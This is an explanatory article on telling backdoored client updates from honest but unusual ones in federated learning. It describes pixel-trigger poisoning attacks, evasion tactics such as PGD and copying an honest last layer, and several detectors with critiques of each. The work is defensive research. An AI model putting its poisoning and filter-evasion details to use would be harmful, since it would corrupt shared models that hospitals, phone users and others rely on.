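# Statistical tests for telling backdoored model updates from honest but unusual ones in federated learning

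## Why an honest client can look like an attacker

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions who hold it. Hospitals, for example, can train a shared image classifier without pooling their patients' scans. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. This protects the data, but it also prevents the server from checking what a client trained on. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. One common defence is to drop abnormal updates. Honest clients with unusual data also send abnormal updates, so the defender needs a statistical way to distinguish these from backdoored ones.

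### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method with phones in mind. Their procedure, federated averaging, remains the usual baseline. It runs in rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current global model.
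2. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a few passes, which gives a local model.
3. The client subtracts the global model from its local model and sends the difference, the update, to the server.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model.

Write $G^r$ for the global model in round $r$, $L_i^{r+1}$ for the local model of client $i$, and $n$ for the number of clients in the round. Then

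$$U_i^r = L_i^{r+1} - G^r, \qquad G^{r+1} = G^r + \delta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^r .$$

Each of these symbols except $n$ and $\delta$ stands for a list of numbers, one per model parameter. ResNet-18, an image network common in this literature, has about eleven million parameters. The server sets the learning rate $\delta$. When $\delta = 1$, the new global model is the average of the local models.

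McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by the size of its dataset. An attacker can lie about that size, so Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) give every client the same weight in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*. With twenty clients, each update counts for one twentieth of the average. This dilution helps the defender. Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that an attacker has to change at least some parameters markedly, or the honest majority will average the change away. If they are right, a working backdoor has to leave some mark on the update.

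### Backdoors and how to score them

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cars, cats and ships. Each client has 2,560 training pictures. In the standard attack of Krauß and Dmitrienko, a malicious client takes a tenth of its pictures (256), stamps a small bright square, called the trigger, in the upper left corner of each, and relabels them all as the attacker's chosen class. Local training then teaches the model both the ordinary task and the rule that a picture with the trigger belongs to that class.

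A backdoor's trigger can be something already present in an unaltered photograph. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The paper also points out that an attacker controls the data and the whole training procedure on a captured client, and can edit the final weights by hand before sending them.

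Two numbers measure success. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model gets right. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered test pictures that get the attacker's answer. The attacker wants both to be high, since a backdoor that wrecks the model will soon draw attention. Krauß and Dmitrienko count an attack as successful when the global model's backdoor accuracy exceeds 60%. Here is one round of theirs with eleven honest clients and nine malicious ones, all with the same mix of classes:

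| Model | Main-task accuracy (%) | Backdoor accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global model before the round | 62.99 | 1.90 |
| Honest local models, on average | 57.58 | 4.56 |
| Poisoned local models, on average | 57.84 | 85.13 |
| Average of all twenty | 63.81 | 42.94 |

The poisoned models perform the ordinary task as well as the honest ones, so a server cannot tell them apart by testing each local model on clean pictures. The values in the last column would reveal the attack, but the server cannot compute them without knowing the trigger. The attack in the table falls short of the 60% mark, but backdoor accuracy after averaging reached 61.96% when the attackers poisoned 30% of their pictures instead of 10%.

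### Three kinds of client data

How easily a poisoned update stands out depends on what the honest updates look like, which depends on how the data are distributed across clients.

In the simplest case, every client's data comes from the same distribution (the data is independent and identically distributed, or IID). In the experiment above, for example, each client had 256 pictures of each of the ten classes. With IID data, honest clients learn much the same thing, so their updates resemble one another.

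All the clients' data can also be skewed to a similar degree. Suppose every client has one main class, and half the pictures in each of its other classes are replaced with pictures of the main class. Each client then has 1,408 pictures of its main class and 128 of each of the other nine. Because the skew is equal across clients, their honest updates land at similar distances from the global model. According to Krauß and Dmitrienko, earlier claims that defences could handle skewed data referred to this setting, and those defences rely on these distances being similar.

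Under inter-client skew, clients' data need not be similar. Any client may have any mix of classes, and some classes may be missing altogether. Krauß and Dmitrienko illustrate this with ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, and a client that has no examples of classes 3 and 6, which in CIFAR-10 are cats and frogs. The clients they generated for their experiments are much more skewed. One has only 2,461 cars and 99 aeroplanes, while another has 2,047 cats and 513 ships, so the two have no class in common. Dmitrienko's 2023 slides, *Confronting Adaptive Attackers in Federated Learning*, place inter-client skew at the "very hard" end of a scale of data settings, and it is also the most realistic one. McMahan and colleagues had already described phone data in this way, noting that one person's typing or photographs will not represent the population and that some people produce far more data than others.

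McMahan and colleagues also put the point as a formula. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average error of a model with parameters $w$ on the data of client $k$, let that client hold $n_k$ of the $n$ examples in the federation, and let $K$ be the number of clients. The federation as a whole wants to minimise

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w),$$

but each client can only work on its own $F_k$. If the examples fell to clients at random, $F_k$ would equal $f$ on average. Under skew, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad guide to $f$. An honest client with odd data is therefore heading for the wrong place, as far as everyone else is concerned, while following its instructions exactly.

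### How both kinds of data move the parameters

It helps to watch a single training step. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Under the usual training loss, a picture with label $y$ pushes the score of class $c$ by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbb{1}[y=c] - p_c ,$$

which is one if $c$ is the picture's label and zero otherwise, minus the probability $p_c$ that the model gave to $c$.

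For the honest client with no pictures of cats or frogs, the first term is always zero for those two classes. Every picture therefore pushes each class's score down by the probability the model still gives that class. Over ten passes through the data, these small pushes add up, and the parameters behind the two scores drift to values that no client with a balanced dataset would reach.

On the poisoned client, the change to the model comes from the 256 stamped pictures. The clean global model gives the attacker's class very little probability on most of them, so at first each one pushes that class's score up by nearly a full unit and the true class's score down. Here too, some parameters move outside the range where most clients' values settle. Both clients ran the same algorithm correctly, and only their data differed.

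Honest models can drift enough during local training to measurably lower their accuracy. In experiments by Krauß and Dmitrienko, one round of local training on balanced data reduced honest models' main-task accuracy from 63% to 58% on average. With one main class per client, it fell from 63% to 47%. Under inter-client skew, in a federation of 100 clients, it fell from 59% to 33%. Averaging the updates recovers some of the lost accuracy, but a server that inspects updates individually does so before they are averaged.

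Dmitrienko illustrates this with a model small enough to plot, the two-parameter line $f(x) = ax + b$. Malicious lines differ from the global line because the attacker altered them, but some honest lines also differ because their clients' data are skewed. Her next slide shows the same problem with clusters of models. With one backdoor and balanced data, the models form two groups. A further group might contain models with a second backdoor or models from honest clients with unusual data, and the positions of the points do not show which.

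The server receives only the updates, not the data behind them. To find the cause of an update, it would have to work back from millions of numbers to the dataset that produced them, and different datasets can produce nearly the same numbers. Updates do leak some information about the data, so some systems hide them from the server too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server cannot inspect individual updates under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets it combine updates without reading any single one. Tests on individual updates therefore require a server that can read them and that clients trust to do so.

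### A measurement of update sizes

In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker's update is larger than an honest one. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a severely skewed class mix, using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.3, a standard way to generate random class shares. Ten clients took part in each round, and one of the 100 was malicious, with a pixel trigger. For every client, they recorded the norm of its updates across the rounds. The norm is the length of an update, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes.

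The malicious client's norms were slightly smaller than those of most honest clients, while some honest clients had datasets that were both very large and very lopsided. A rule that dropped the updates with the largest norms would have kept the attacker and removed honest participants. Direction did not distinguish the attacker either. When Li and colleagues projected the last layer of each model onto its two main axes of variation, the backdoored models fell in the middle of the others. They also found that clients with larger and more variable norms were misjudged more often.

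This result comes from one dataset and one attacker, and Li and colleagues were arguing for their own detector, which examines how a submitted model behaves and ignores its parameters. The malicious client's data was also ordinary in size and skew, and an attacker with more unusual data would presumably have stood out more. Still, the result fits the mechanism above, since stamping a trigger on a small share of a client's images is a modest change compared with missing half the classes. Some other metric, or several together, might still separate malicious and honest updates. MESAS, the method Krauß and Dmitrienko propose, combines six metrics with statistical tests on the assumption that this is possible.

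### Filtering and its alternatives

Filtering, which finds and removes bad updates, is one of three responses to poisoning. The second, robust averaging, replaces the plain mean with a rule that extreme values cannot skew. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum picks the single update closest to its neighbours. The third response caps the length of every update (clipping) and adds random noise, so that no client has much influence. Both alternatives to filtering can reduce accuracy. In the round tabulated above, Krauß and Dmitrienko found that the median cut main-task accuracy from about 64% to 51% and left backdoor accuracy at 45%, slightly above the 43% with no defence. Clipping alone changed almost nothing. Clipping with noise cut main-task accuracy to 51%, while backdoor accuracy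 rose to 61%. The trimmed mean preserved main-task accuracy but did not weaken the backdoor. This was hardly a fair test, because it trimmed only 5% from each end, or one value in twenty, against nine attackers. Robust averaging can also suppress honest outliers. *Fairis* (2026) observes that these rules all assume malicious updates are statistical outliers. The median does not label any client malicious, but a client with rare data still loses its influence. Filtering leaves the surviving updates intact, so the harm it does depends on how often it removes the wrong client.

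### The majority assumption

After a filter splits the updates into two groups, it must still classify one as honest. Without data to check against, it usually treats the larger group and the median client as honest. This relies on the majority assumption, that more than half of the clients in each round are honest. With twenty clients, that means at most nine attackers.

An honest majority in each round is a stronger requirement than an honest majority overall. Suppose that 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random. The chance that five or more of the ten are malicious is about 14%, or roughly one round in seven. An attacker who can wait will get such a round, though the backdoor may then have to survive the honest rounds that follow.

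Honest outliers also shrink the honest majority. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that in one of their attacks, with nine malicious clients out of twenty and one honest outlier, MESAS excluded 81% of the honest clients. It still excluded the attackers, and the researchers could not reproduce the situation deliberately. But the result shows that an eleven-to-nine majority is fragile when one of the eleven looks unusual.

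### What a false positive costs

A false positive here is an honest update that the detector flags as malicious. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this a common risk when client data differ, and says the client may lose its reputation, its place in later tasks, and any payment for taking part. The paper says developers should ask whether excluding a legitimate client does more harm than missing an attacker. The answer will vary by application, because missing an attacker is more serious in a driving system, where a backdoor could kill someone, than in a keyboard that suggests words.

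Excluding an honest client also deprives the shared model of data. The client with 2,461 car pictures looks about as suspicious as an honest client can, with 96% of its pictures in one class, but it also holds a third of all the car pictures in its federation of twenty clients. In a hospital network, the equivalent might be the only clinic that treats a rare disease. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues, who found that classical robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, and that this particularly affects minority groups.

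These mistakes also tend to fall on the same clients. A client's data change slowly, if at all, so whatever made its update look odd in round one will probably still be there in round fifty. The detector then drops that client again and again, and the global model never learns from its data. If the detector instead wrongly dropped one honest client in twenty at random, each would miss only an occasional round and the model would hardly suffer.

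## Measuring weights and updates

With twenty clients and ResNet-18, the server receives twenty lists of about eleven million numbers each. It first reduces each list to a few numbers, called metrics, which it can compare across clients. A useful metric has different ranges for honest and poisoned updates. But every metric discards nearly all the information in the update, so it can't detect an attack that changes only the discarded part.

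### The six metrics of MESAS

As before, $G$ is the global model, $L$ a client's local model and $U$ its update, now without the indices for client and round. Each has parameters numbered from 1 to $d$. MESAS, the detector of Krauß and Dmitrienko, uses six metrics:

| Metric | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| COS | $1 - \dfrac{L \cdot G}{\lVert L \rVert \, \lVert G \rVert}$ | Cosine distance between local and global model |
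| EUCL | $\sqrt{\sum_j U_j^2}$ | Euclidean distance, the length of the update |
| COUNT | number of $j$ with $L_j > G_j$ | How many parameters rose |
| VAR | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (L_j - \bar L)^2$ | Scatter of the local model's parameters around their mean $\bar L$ |
| MIN | smallest non-zero $\lvert U_j \rvert$ | Smallest change |
| MAX | largest $\lvert U_j \rvert$ | Largest change |

EUCL detects an attacker who scales up an update to outweigh the honest ones, but misses one whose update has an ordinary length. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that their standard pixel backdoor did not show up in Euclidean distance, so clipping the updates barely weakened it.

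COS measures the difference in direction between the local and global models. It is 0 when they point the same way from the origin and 1 when they are at right angles. The main text of the paper defines COS as the distance between these two models, but the formula in the appendix has only one vector, the update, inside the cosine function, which takes two. According to the main text, scaling an update changes COS. Scaling changes the angle between the two models but not the angle between the update and the global model, so the main text's definition is almost certainly the intended one.

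On that definition COS overlaps a good deal with EUCL. When the update is small compared with the model,

$$\text{COS} \approx \frac{\lVert U_\perp \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert G \rVert^2},$$

where $U_\perp$ is the part of the update at right angles to $G$. Since $G$ is the same for every client, COS mostly measures length again, leaving out whatever merely stretches or shrinks the existing weights.

Unlike either distance, COUNT can distinguish two local models that lie at the same angle and distance from the global model but on opposite sides of it. If one update is the exact reverse of another, every weight that rises in the first falls in the second, so a count of seven million rises might become four million.

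Krauß and Dmitrienko describe VAR as a model's "functionality level", because a clearly different variance points to a model that behaves differently. But models with the same variance can also behave differently. For example, randomly shuffling all of a model's parameters would destroy the model and leave VAR unchanged. Krauß and Dmitrienko also say that a few extreme values do not affect the variance. Variance is usually sensitive to outliers, but these models have so many parameters that a few outliers make little difference. Moving one parameter in eleven million by a full unit adds only about a ten-millionth to the variance.

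MAX covers that gap, since one extreme parameter is enough to change it. In the experiments, it detected a backdoor whose trigger was a striped background behind a car. COS and EUCL detected a different attack, which stamped the trigger only on pictures that already belonged to the attacker's class. MIN is harder to interpret. Both MIN and EUCL responded when attackers added a training penalty to get past Krum. But among eleven million changes, some will be close to zero whoever did the training, so MIN is probably more informative in a small layer than over a whole model.

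### Two clients at the same distance

A model with four parameters shows how these metrics can disagree. Let the global model be (1, 1, 1, 1). Client A returns (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and client B returns (1.2, 1, 1, 1). The table also includes the Manhattan distance, $\sum_j \lvert U_j \rvert$, which adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them.

| Metric | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
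| EUCL | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| COS | 0.0050 | 0.0034 |
| COUNT | 2 | 1 |
| VAR | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| MIN | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MAX | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Manhattan | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A server that used only Euclidean distance would treat clients A and B as identical. The other metrics separate them because A made four small changes and B made one large one.

B looks like the more likely attacker, but that depends on what its one altered parameter does. Suppose the four parameters are the weights of four picture features in the score for "ship": a bright spot in the upper left corner, a hull, a mast and open water. A training step changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, the push on the ship score and the strength of that feature in the picture, so the weight of an absent feature does not change.

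An attacker stamps a bright square in the corner of some cat pictures and labels them as ships. Cats have no hull, mast or water, so only the first weight rises. The attacker's untouched pictures add almost nothing to the update if the model already classifies them correctly. Suppose an honest client has only ship pictures, all taken at night by one harbour camera. Each picture is black except for a lamp in the upper left corner. Again only the first weight rises, and with the right number of training steps both clients return (1.2, 1, 1, 1).

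Every metric in the table depends only on the local and global models, so each has the same value for both clients, and no threshold or combination of metrics can separate them. The honest client has also taught the model the same bad rule, that a bright corner means a ship. Two real networks would never match in all eleven million parameters, but a detector with six metrics can confuse them when all six values fall in the same range.

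### One layer at a time

MESAS calculates the six metrics for the whole model and for each layer. Krauß and Dmitrienko note that simple backdoors are in the last few layers, but more sophisticated ones can be elsewhere. A whole-model metric can dilute a change to one part of the model until it is undetectable.

The last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 contains 5,130 of the model's eleven million parameters. Suppose every parameter in an honest update changes by about the same amount, and an attacker triples the changes in the last layer only. The Euclidean length of the last layer's update then triples, but the length of the whole update grows by only 0.2%, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between clients.

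Inspecting only the last layer would take less computation, but an attacker could then keep the backdoor out of that layer. FoolsGold, an older defence that compares the directions of last-layer updates, removed the pixel backdoor in the standard experiment. It failed when the attackers copied an honest last layer into their models and trained the backdoor into the remaining layers.

Measuring every layer separately requires many comparisons. If ResNet-18 counts as 18 layers, six metrics on each layer and on the whole model give 114 values per client, or 2,280 for twenty clients. Software usually stores the network as 62 separate blocks of parameters, and treating each block as a layer would raise the count to 378 per client. The computing time is modest, with MESAS taking 24.37 seconds on average, compared with 0.12 for plain averaging. A more serious problem is that an honest client has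 114 chances to look abnormal. These chances are not independent, since a client whose weights move far in one layer tends to move far in others. The significance level of the tests has to allow for this.

### Manhattan distance in high dimensions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* that Euclidean distance is a poor metric for neural networks because the networks have so many parameters. They add Manhattan distance to Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, and justify this mathematically.

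Their argument starts from the relative contrast of a set of distances,

$$\frac{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}{D_{\min}},$$

where $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest distances from some reference point. A theorem by Beyer and colleagues gives a condition under which the relative contrast tends to zero as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. The nearest and furthest points then become almost equally far away. Huang and colleagues next take a result about the absolute gap, $D_{\max} - D_{\min}$. For the distance $\left(\sum_j \lvert U_j \rvert^k\right)^{1/k}$, the expected gap grows in proportion to

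$$d^{\,1/k - 1/2}.$$

The gap grows like $\sqrt d$ for Manhattan distance ($k = 1$) but approaches a constant for Euclidean distance ($k = 2$). With eleven million parameters, $\sqrt d$ is about 3,300. Huang and colleagues conclude that Manhattan distance discriminates much better than Euclidean distance.

The argument begins with a relative contrast and ends with an absolute gap. Manhattan distances are themselves larger: under the usual assumption of independent parameters they grow like $d$, while Euclidean distances grow like $\sqrt d$. Dividing each gap by its typical distance gives

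$$\frac{\sqrt d}{d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \quad \text{(Manhattan)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \quad \text{(Euclidean)},$$

so the relative contrast shrinks at the same rate for both. The factor of $\sqrt d$ is a change of units. Measuring people's heights in millimetres makes every difference a thousand times larger than in metres, and it doesn't help anyone tell two people apart. The joint score that Huang and colleagues use also rescales each metric, which cancels the factor.

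A small advantage remains. If the parameter changes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the standard deviation of the Manhattan distance is about $0.76/\sqrt d$ of its mean, compared with $0.71/\sqrt d$ for Euclidean distance. With eleven million parameters, these ratios are 0.023% and 0.021%.

Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, directly tested whether greater contrast improves classification. On random points, Manhattan distance almost always had a higher relative contrast than Euclidean distance, but the difference shrank as dimensions were added. They then tested an eleven-nearest-neighbour classifier on 37 tasks from 25 public databases. The choice between Manhattan and Euclidean distance made no statistically significant difference to its performance, and greater contrast did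 not mean better classification. The databases had at most 5,000 attributes, far fewer than a neural network has parameters, and none of the tasks involved backdoors.

*Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) extends the concentration result to cosine distance and to Chebyshev distance, which MAX measures, so switching to either one does not avoid the problem.

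Concentration is also probably not the real problem in federated learning. Beyer's theorem applies only if the relative variation in distances approaches zero as dimensions are added. But in the *Coward* experiment, honest updates varied widely in length, and length didn't help identify the attacker's update because it fell within the honest range.

Manhattan distance does add information about how an update is spread across parameters. For a fixed Euclidean length, it is smallest when one parameter makes the whole change and $\sqrt d$ times larger when all $d$ parameters change equally. Client A is at the upper extreme, with a Manhattan distance of 0.4, and client B is at the lower, with 0.2. An update that an attacker has shortened to an ordinary Euclidean length may therefore still have an unusual Manhattan distance.

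Huang and colleagues tried each combination of metrics on CIFAR-10 against three attacks. Model replacement scales an update up so that it dominates the average. The PGD attack (projected gradient descent) keeps the poisoned model within a fixed Euclidean distance of the global one. Edge-case PGD does the same, with poisoned pictures of a kind that honest clients are unlikely to have. These are the resulting backdoor accuracies, in per cent:

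| Metrics | Model replacement | PGD | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.80 | 14.44 | 55.10 |
| Manhattan | 0.56 | 25.56 | 64.80 |
| Euclidean | 0.56 | 17.78 | 54.08 |
| Cosine | 2.22 | 30.00 | 66.84 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 1.11 | 28.63 | 67.35 |
| Manhattan and cosine | 1.67 | 23.68 | 6.63 |
| Cosine and Euclidean | 0.56 | 16.11 | 63.78 |
| All three | 0.56 | 0.56 | 3.06 |

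Manhattan distance alone did worse than Euclidean distance alone on both PGD attacks, the opposite of what the $\sqrt d$ argument implies. It also did worse than no defence at all, presumably because the filter removed honest updates and so increased the attackers' share of the average. Shape alone doesn't explain the results either, since Manhattan and Euclidean distance together did badly. But dropping Manhattan distance from the full set brought the edge-case backdoor back, at 64%. The experiment is good evidence for using several metrics, including Manhattan distance, but it does not support the $\sqrt d$ argument.

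### Direction and sign

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) presents AlignIns, a detector that uses two metrics to look for malicious updates by their direction rather than their length.

Temporal direction alignment is the cosine similarity between the update and the global model:

$$\omega = \frac{U \cdot G}{\lVert U \rVert \, \lVert G \rVert}.$$

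Alignment uses the update where COS uses the local model. Local models that stay close to $G$ point in nearly the same direction as $G$, so their COS values are tiny (0.0050 and 0.0034 in the four-parameter example). The alignment is 0 for client A, whose increases and decreases cancel out, and 0.5 for client B, whose update lengthens the model.

One reason to prefer direction, according to Xu and colleagues, is that updates shrink as the model converges, so their lengths become less informative late in training. This argument works only if the gap between honest and malicious lengths shrinks faster than the lengths themselves. If every update halves in length, for example, the ratios between the clients' lengths stay the same.

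The other metric, masked principal sign alignment, checks individual parameters. For each parameter $j$, the server takes a vote among the clients on whether it should rise or fall, which gives a majority sign $p_j$. It then takes the $k$ largest changes in a client's update and calculates the share whose signs agree with the vote:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{k}\,\#\{\,j \text{ among the } k \text{ largest changes} : \operatorname{sgn}(U_j) = p_j\,\}.$$

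By default, $k$ is 30% of all parameters, or about 3.3 million in ResNet-18. The measure uses more information than COUNT, which records how many parameters increased but not which ones. Restricting it to large changes keeps millions of trivial ones from obscuring the signal.

Honest outliers make this difficult. The client with no cats or frogs in its data makes some of its largest changes in a direction that clients with both would vote against. Selecting the largest changes may therefore select those that most clearly reflect the skew in its data.

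Xu and colleagues tested two direction metrics, temporal alignment and sign alignment, against a pixel-type attack on CIFAR-10 with twenty clients, four of them malicious. On IID data, either metric alone kept backdoor accuracy below 4%. On skewed data, backdoor accuracy was 78% with temporal alignment alone, 94% with sign alignment alone and 47% with both. It fell to 1.7% only after the server also clipped the surviving updates to their median length. Raising $k$ to include more parameters made the two metrics less effective, but the effect was not steady. Backdoor accuracy was 78% when they used half the parameters and 62% when they used 70%.

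### Structural traces

An attacker who keeps the length and direction of an update normal may still distribute the change oddly within the model. FedMAST, a detector that Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, propose, looks for this with 22 features in five families:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Overall geometry | Length of the update; distance from the round's mean update |
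| Direction | Cosine similarity to the mean of the other clients; agreement in sign with past accepted updates |
| Distribution over layers | Length of the last layer's change as a share of the total |
| Spectrum and shape | Concentration of the last layer's change; skewness and heavy tails in earlier layers |
| Consistency across layers | Direction of a single layer compared with the other clients |

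Such ratios can reveal changes that barely affect the length of the whole update. In the ResNet-18 calculation, tripling the last layer's changes lengthened the update by 0.2% but raised that layer's share of the length from 2.2% to 6.5%. An honest client with missing classes may also have an unusual share, since much of its drift is in the last layer.

The spectral features are computed from the singular values of a layer's change, written as a matrix. These values measure the strength of the change along a set of perpendicular directions. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the layer changed mostly along one direction. Spectral entropy is high when the strength is spread evenly across these directions.

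To put all the features on one scale, FedMAST subtracts the round's median and divides by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect:

$$z = \frac{x - \operatorname{med}(x)}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{MAD}(x)}.$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, and the constant makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. FedMAST then scores four "squeeze pairs" of features by $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two features in a pair. One pair combines the update's distance from past accepted updates with the length of the change in a late stage of the network. An attacker who keeps the overall distance small by packing the change into late layers should lower the first value and raise the second.

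Subramanian and colleagues describe this as a test of whether paired features remain coherent, but the formula ignores how the two features normally vary together. If they usually rise together, scores of 3 and 3 are less surprising than 3 and −3, yet the formula gives both pairs 4.2. It does catch a client that is moderately unusual on both features.

Six further spectral features follow each client over time. The server averages their standardised values into a signed score,

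$$s = \overline{z}_{\text{entropy}} - \overline{z}_{\text{concentration}},$$

and keeps a running average of $s$ over the rounds in which the client appears. Small deviations in the same direction accumulate, while random ones tend to cancel. This requires a stable pseudonym for each client. The score rises when a client's changes are spread over more directions than its peers' changes, so the honest client at risk is presumably one with unusually varied data. Its data will be just as varied next month, and a running average cannot distinguish that from a persistent attack.

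### Critical layers

FedSurrogate, by Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), concentrates on a few layers and chooses them afresh each round. For each layer $\ell$, the server calculates the average cosine distance between all pairs of clients' updates:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{U_i^\ell \cdot U_j^\ell}{\lVert U_i^\ell \rVert \, \lVert U_j^\ell \rVert}\right).$$

The method divides each $d_\ell$ by the median over layers, keeps the five layers with the highest ratios and groups the clients by their updates in those layers. The reasoning is that attackers push certain layers towards the backdoor while honest clients do not, so the clients' updates differ most in those layers. Twenty clients form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair in each of 18 layers would require 3,420 cosine distances.

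Skewed data can produce larger differences between updates than an attack. Suppose nineteen honest clients change a layer in the same direction and one attacker changes it in the opposite direction. Nineteen pairs are then at cosine distance 2 and the rest at 0, so the average is 0.2. If twenty honest clients with data from different classes change a layer at right angles to one another, the average is 1 with no attacker present. The selected layers are therefore the ones where clients differ most, whether because of an attack or skewed data.

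To correct mistakes in the grouping, Abacha and colleagues use an alignment score on a fixed set of middle and late layers. Let $g_i$ be a client's update in those layers and $g^*$ the average over all clients, weighted by the number of examples each reports. The score comes down to

$$\hat s_i = \frac{(g_i - g^*) \cdot g^*}{\lVert g_i - g^* \rVert \, \lVert g^* \rVert},$$

which is positive for a client that goes further than average in the average direction. The paper describes high scores as a sign of honesty, but its algorithm removes trusted clients with unusually high scores and readmits suspects with low ones. Anyone implementing the method has to settle which is meant. The formula itself does not favour either reading, because the weighted average of $(g_i - g^*) \cdot g^*$ over all clients is exactly zero. Unless every one of these products is zero, some clients score above zero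 and others below it, even in a round where everyone is honest.

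## Measuring how the submitted models behave

The server can also run the models it receives. It feeds the same inputs, called probes, to every local model and compares the outputs of the last layer or of the hidden layers before it. This comparison cannot distinguish models with identical parameters, such as those of the attacker and the harbour client in the four-parameter example. But most poisoned models resemble honest ones only in their weight metrics, and running them on a picture with the trigger would expose them immediately.

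The server has no such picture, however. Weight metrics need no inputs, but a detector that runs the models does. The methods below use random noise, the clients' own data, a small test set on the server, or pictures unrelated to the task.

### DeepSight and the variety of labels

In *DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) estimate how varied a client's training labels were and treat too little variety as suspicious. They reason that a backdoor is a simple task that needs a lot of repetition. An attacker who wants a phone keyboard to suggest "delicious" after "pasta from astoria tastes" has to train on that sentence often, or averaging will dilute the backdoor. "Delicious" then dominates the client's labels. An honest client with unusual but varied data should pass, because the server no longer treats an update's distance from the majority as evidence of an attack.

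The estimate comes from the output layer, which has one neuron per class. For class $i$, the server adds up the absolute changes in the neuron's bias $b_i$ and its incoming weights $w_{i,h}$, then normalises the result:

$$E_i = \lvert \Delta b_i \rvert + \sum_h \lvert \Delta w_{i,h} \rvert, \qquad C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}.$$

Scaling the whole update multiplies the numerator and denominator of the second fraction by the same factor, so $C_i$ doesn't change. For each client, the server counts how many of the $P$ classes have a $C_i$ greater than $\max(0.01, 1/P)$ times that client's largest $C_i$. It flags a model if its count is below half the median.

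With ten classes, the fraction is a tenth. Because the energies $E_i$ are squared, a class isn't counted when its energy is less than about 32% of the largest. Suppose a class's energy is proportional to how often its label occurs. This is roughly the idea behind the count, although pictures of other classes also change a neuron's weights. For a client with balanced data, all ten classes are counted. In the standard attack, which relabels a tenth of the pictures, the attacker's target class ends up with about 486 pictures and each of the others with about 230. All ten classes are still counted, so the attacker passes. If the attacker relabels half the pictures, the target class has 1,408 and each of the others has 128. Only the target class is counted, so the server flags the model.

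But 1,408 and 128 are also the numbers for the honest client with one main class described earlier, so the label count cannot distinguish that client from an attacker. If it is the only client with such narrow data, the median is ten and the server flags it. If every client has one main class, the median is one and the cut-off is a half. Every model's label count is at least one, because its largest class is always counted, so the server can't flag anyone, including the attackers.

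DeepSight therefore groups similar models before it excludes any. This is where the random inputs come in:

1. The server feeds 20,000 random inputs $s_m$ to the global model and each local model. For each class, it averages the ratio of the local model's probability to the global model's:
$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{m} \frac{f_i(s_m; L)}{f_i(s_m; G)}.$$
Training on many examples of a class raises its probability slightly on any input, even noise. Clients with similar labels should therefore have similar ratios. The server repeats this with three sets of inputs.
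2. It clusters the models by these ratios, by their normalised energies $C_i$ and by the cosine distances between their output-bias changes, then merges the results into one grouping.
3. It accepts a group if it flagged fewer than a third of the members, and otherwise removes the whole group.
4. It clips the surviving updates to the median length and averages them.

The grouping can keep an honest client that the label count flagged by mistake, if most of the other clients in its group passed. It can also remove honest clients that passed, since two flags in a group of six remove all six clients.

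DeepSight worked well on naturally skewed data. In a text-prediction test, each of the 100 clients in the round held one Reddit user's posts, and 10 clients were malicious. DeepSight removed every attacker and no honest client. FLGuard, a defence that excludes outliers, also stopped the backdoor, but only 20% of the models it removed were poisoned, which implies that it removed about 39 of the 90 honest clients. DeepSight also did well on network traffic from 24 types of smart-home device, where on average 99.7% of the models it removed were poisoned.

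The attackers in the network experiments, though, poisoned half their data except in tests that varied the poisoning rate. When Rieger and colleagues lowered the rate to 8% or 10%, the filter missed 6 of 25 poisoned models, and at 5% it missed all of them. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 uses a rate of 10%. Their CIFAR-10 test had 20 attackers among 100 clients, and 80% of the models that the filter accepted were honest, the same share as if it had accepted every model. Backdoor accuracy still fell from 100% to zero, so the later stages of the defence must have stopped the attack.

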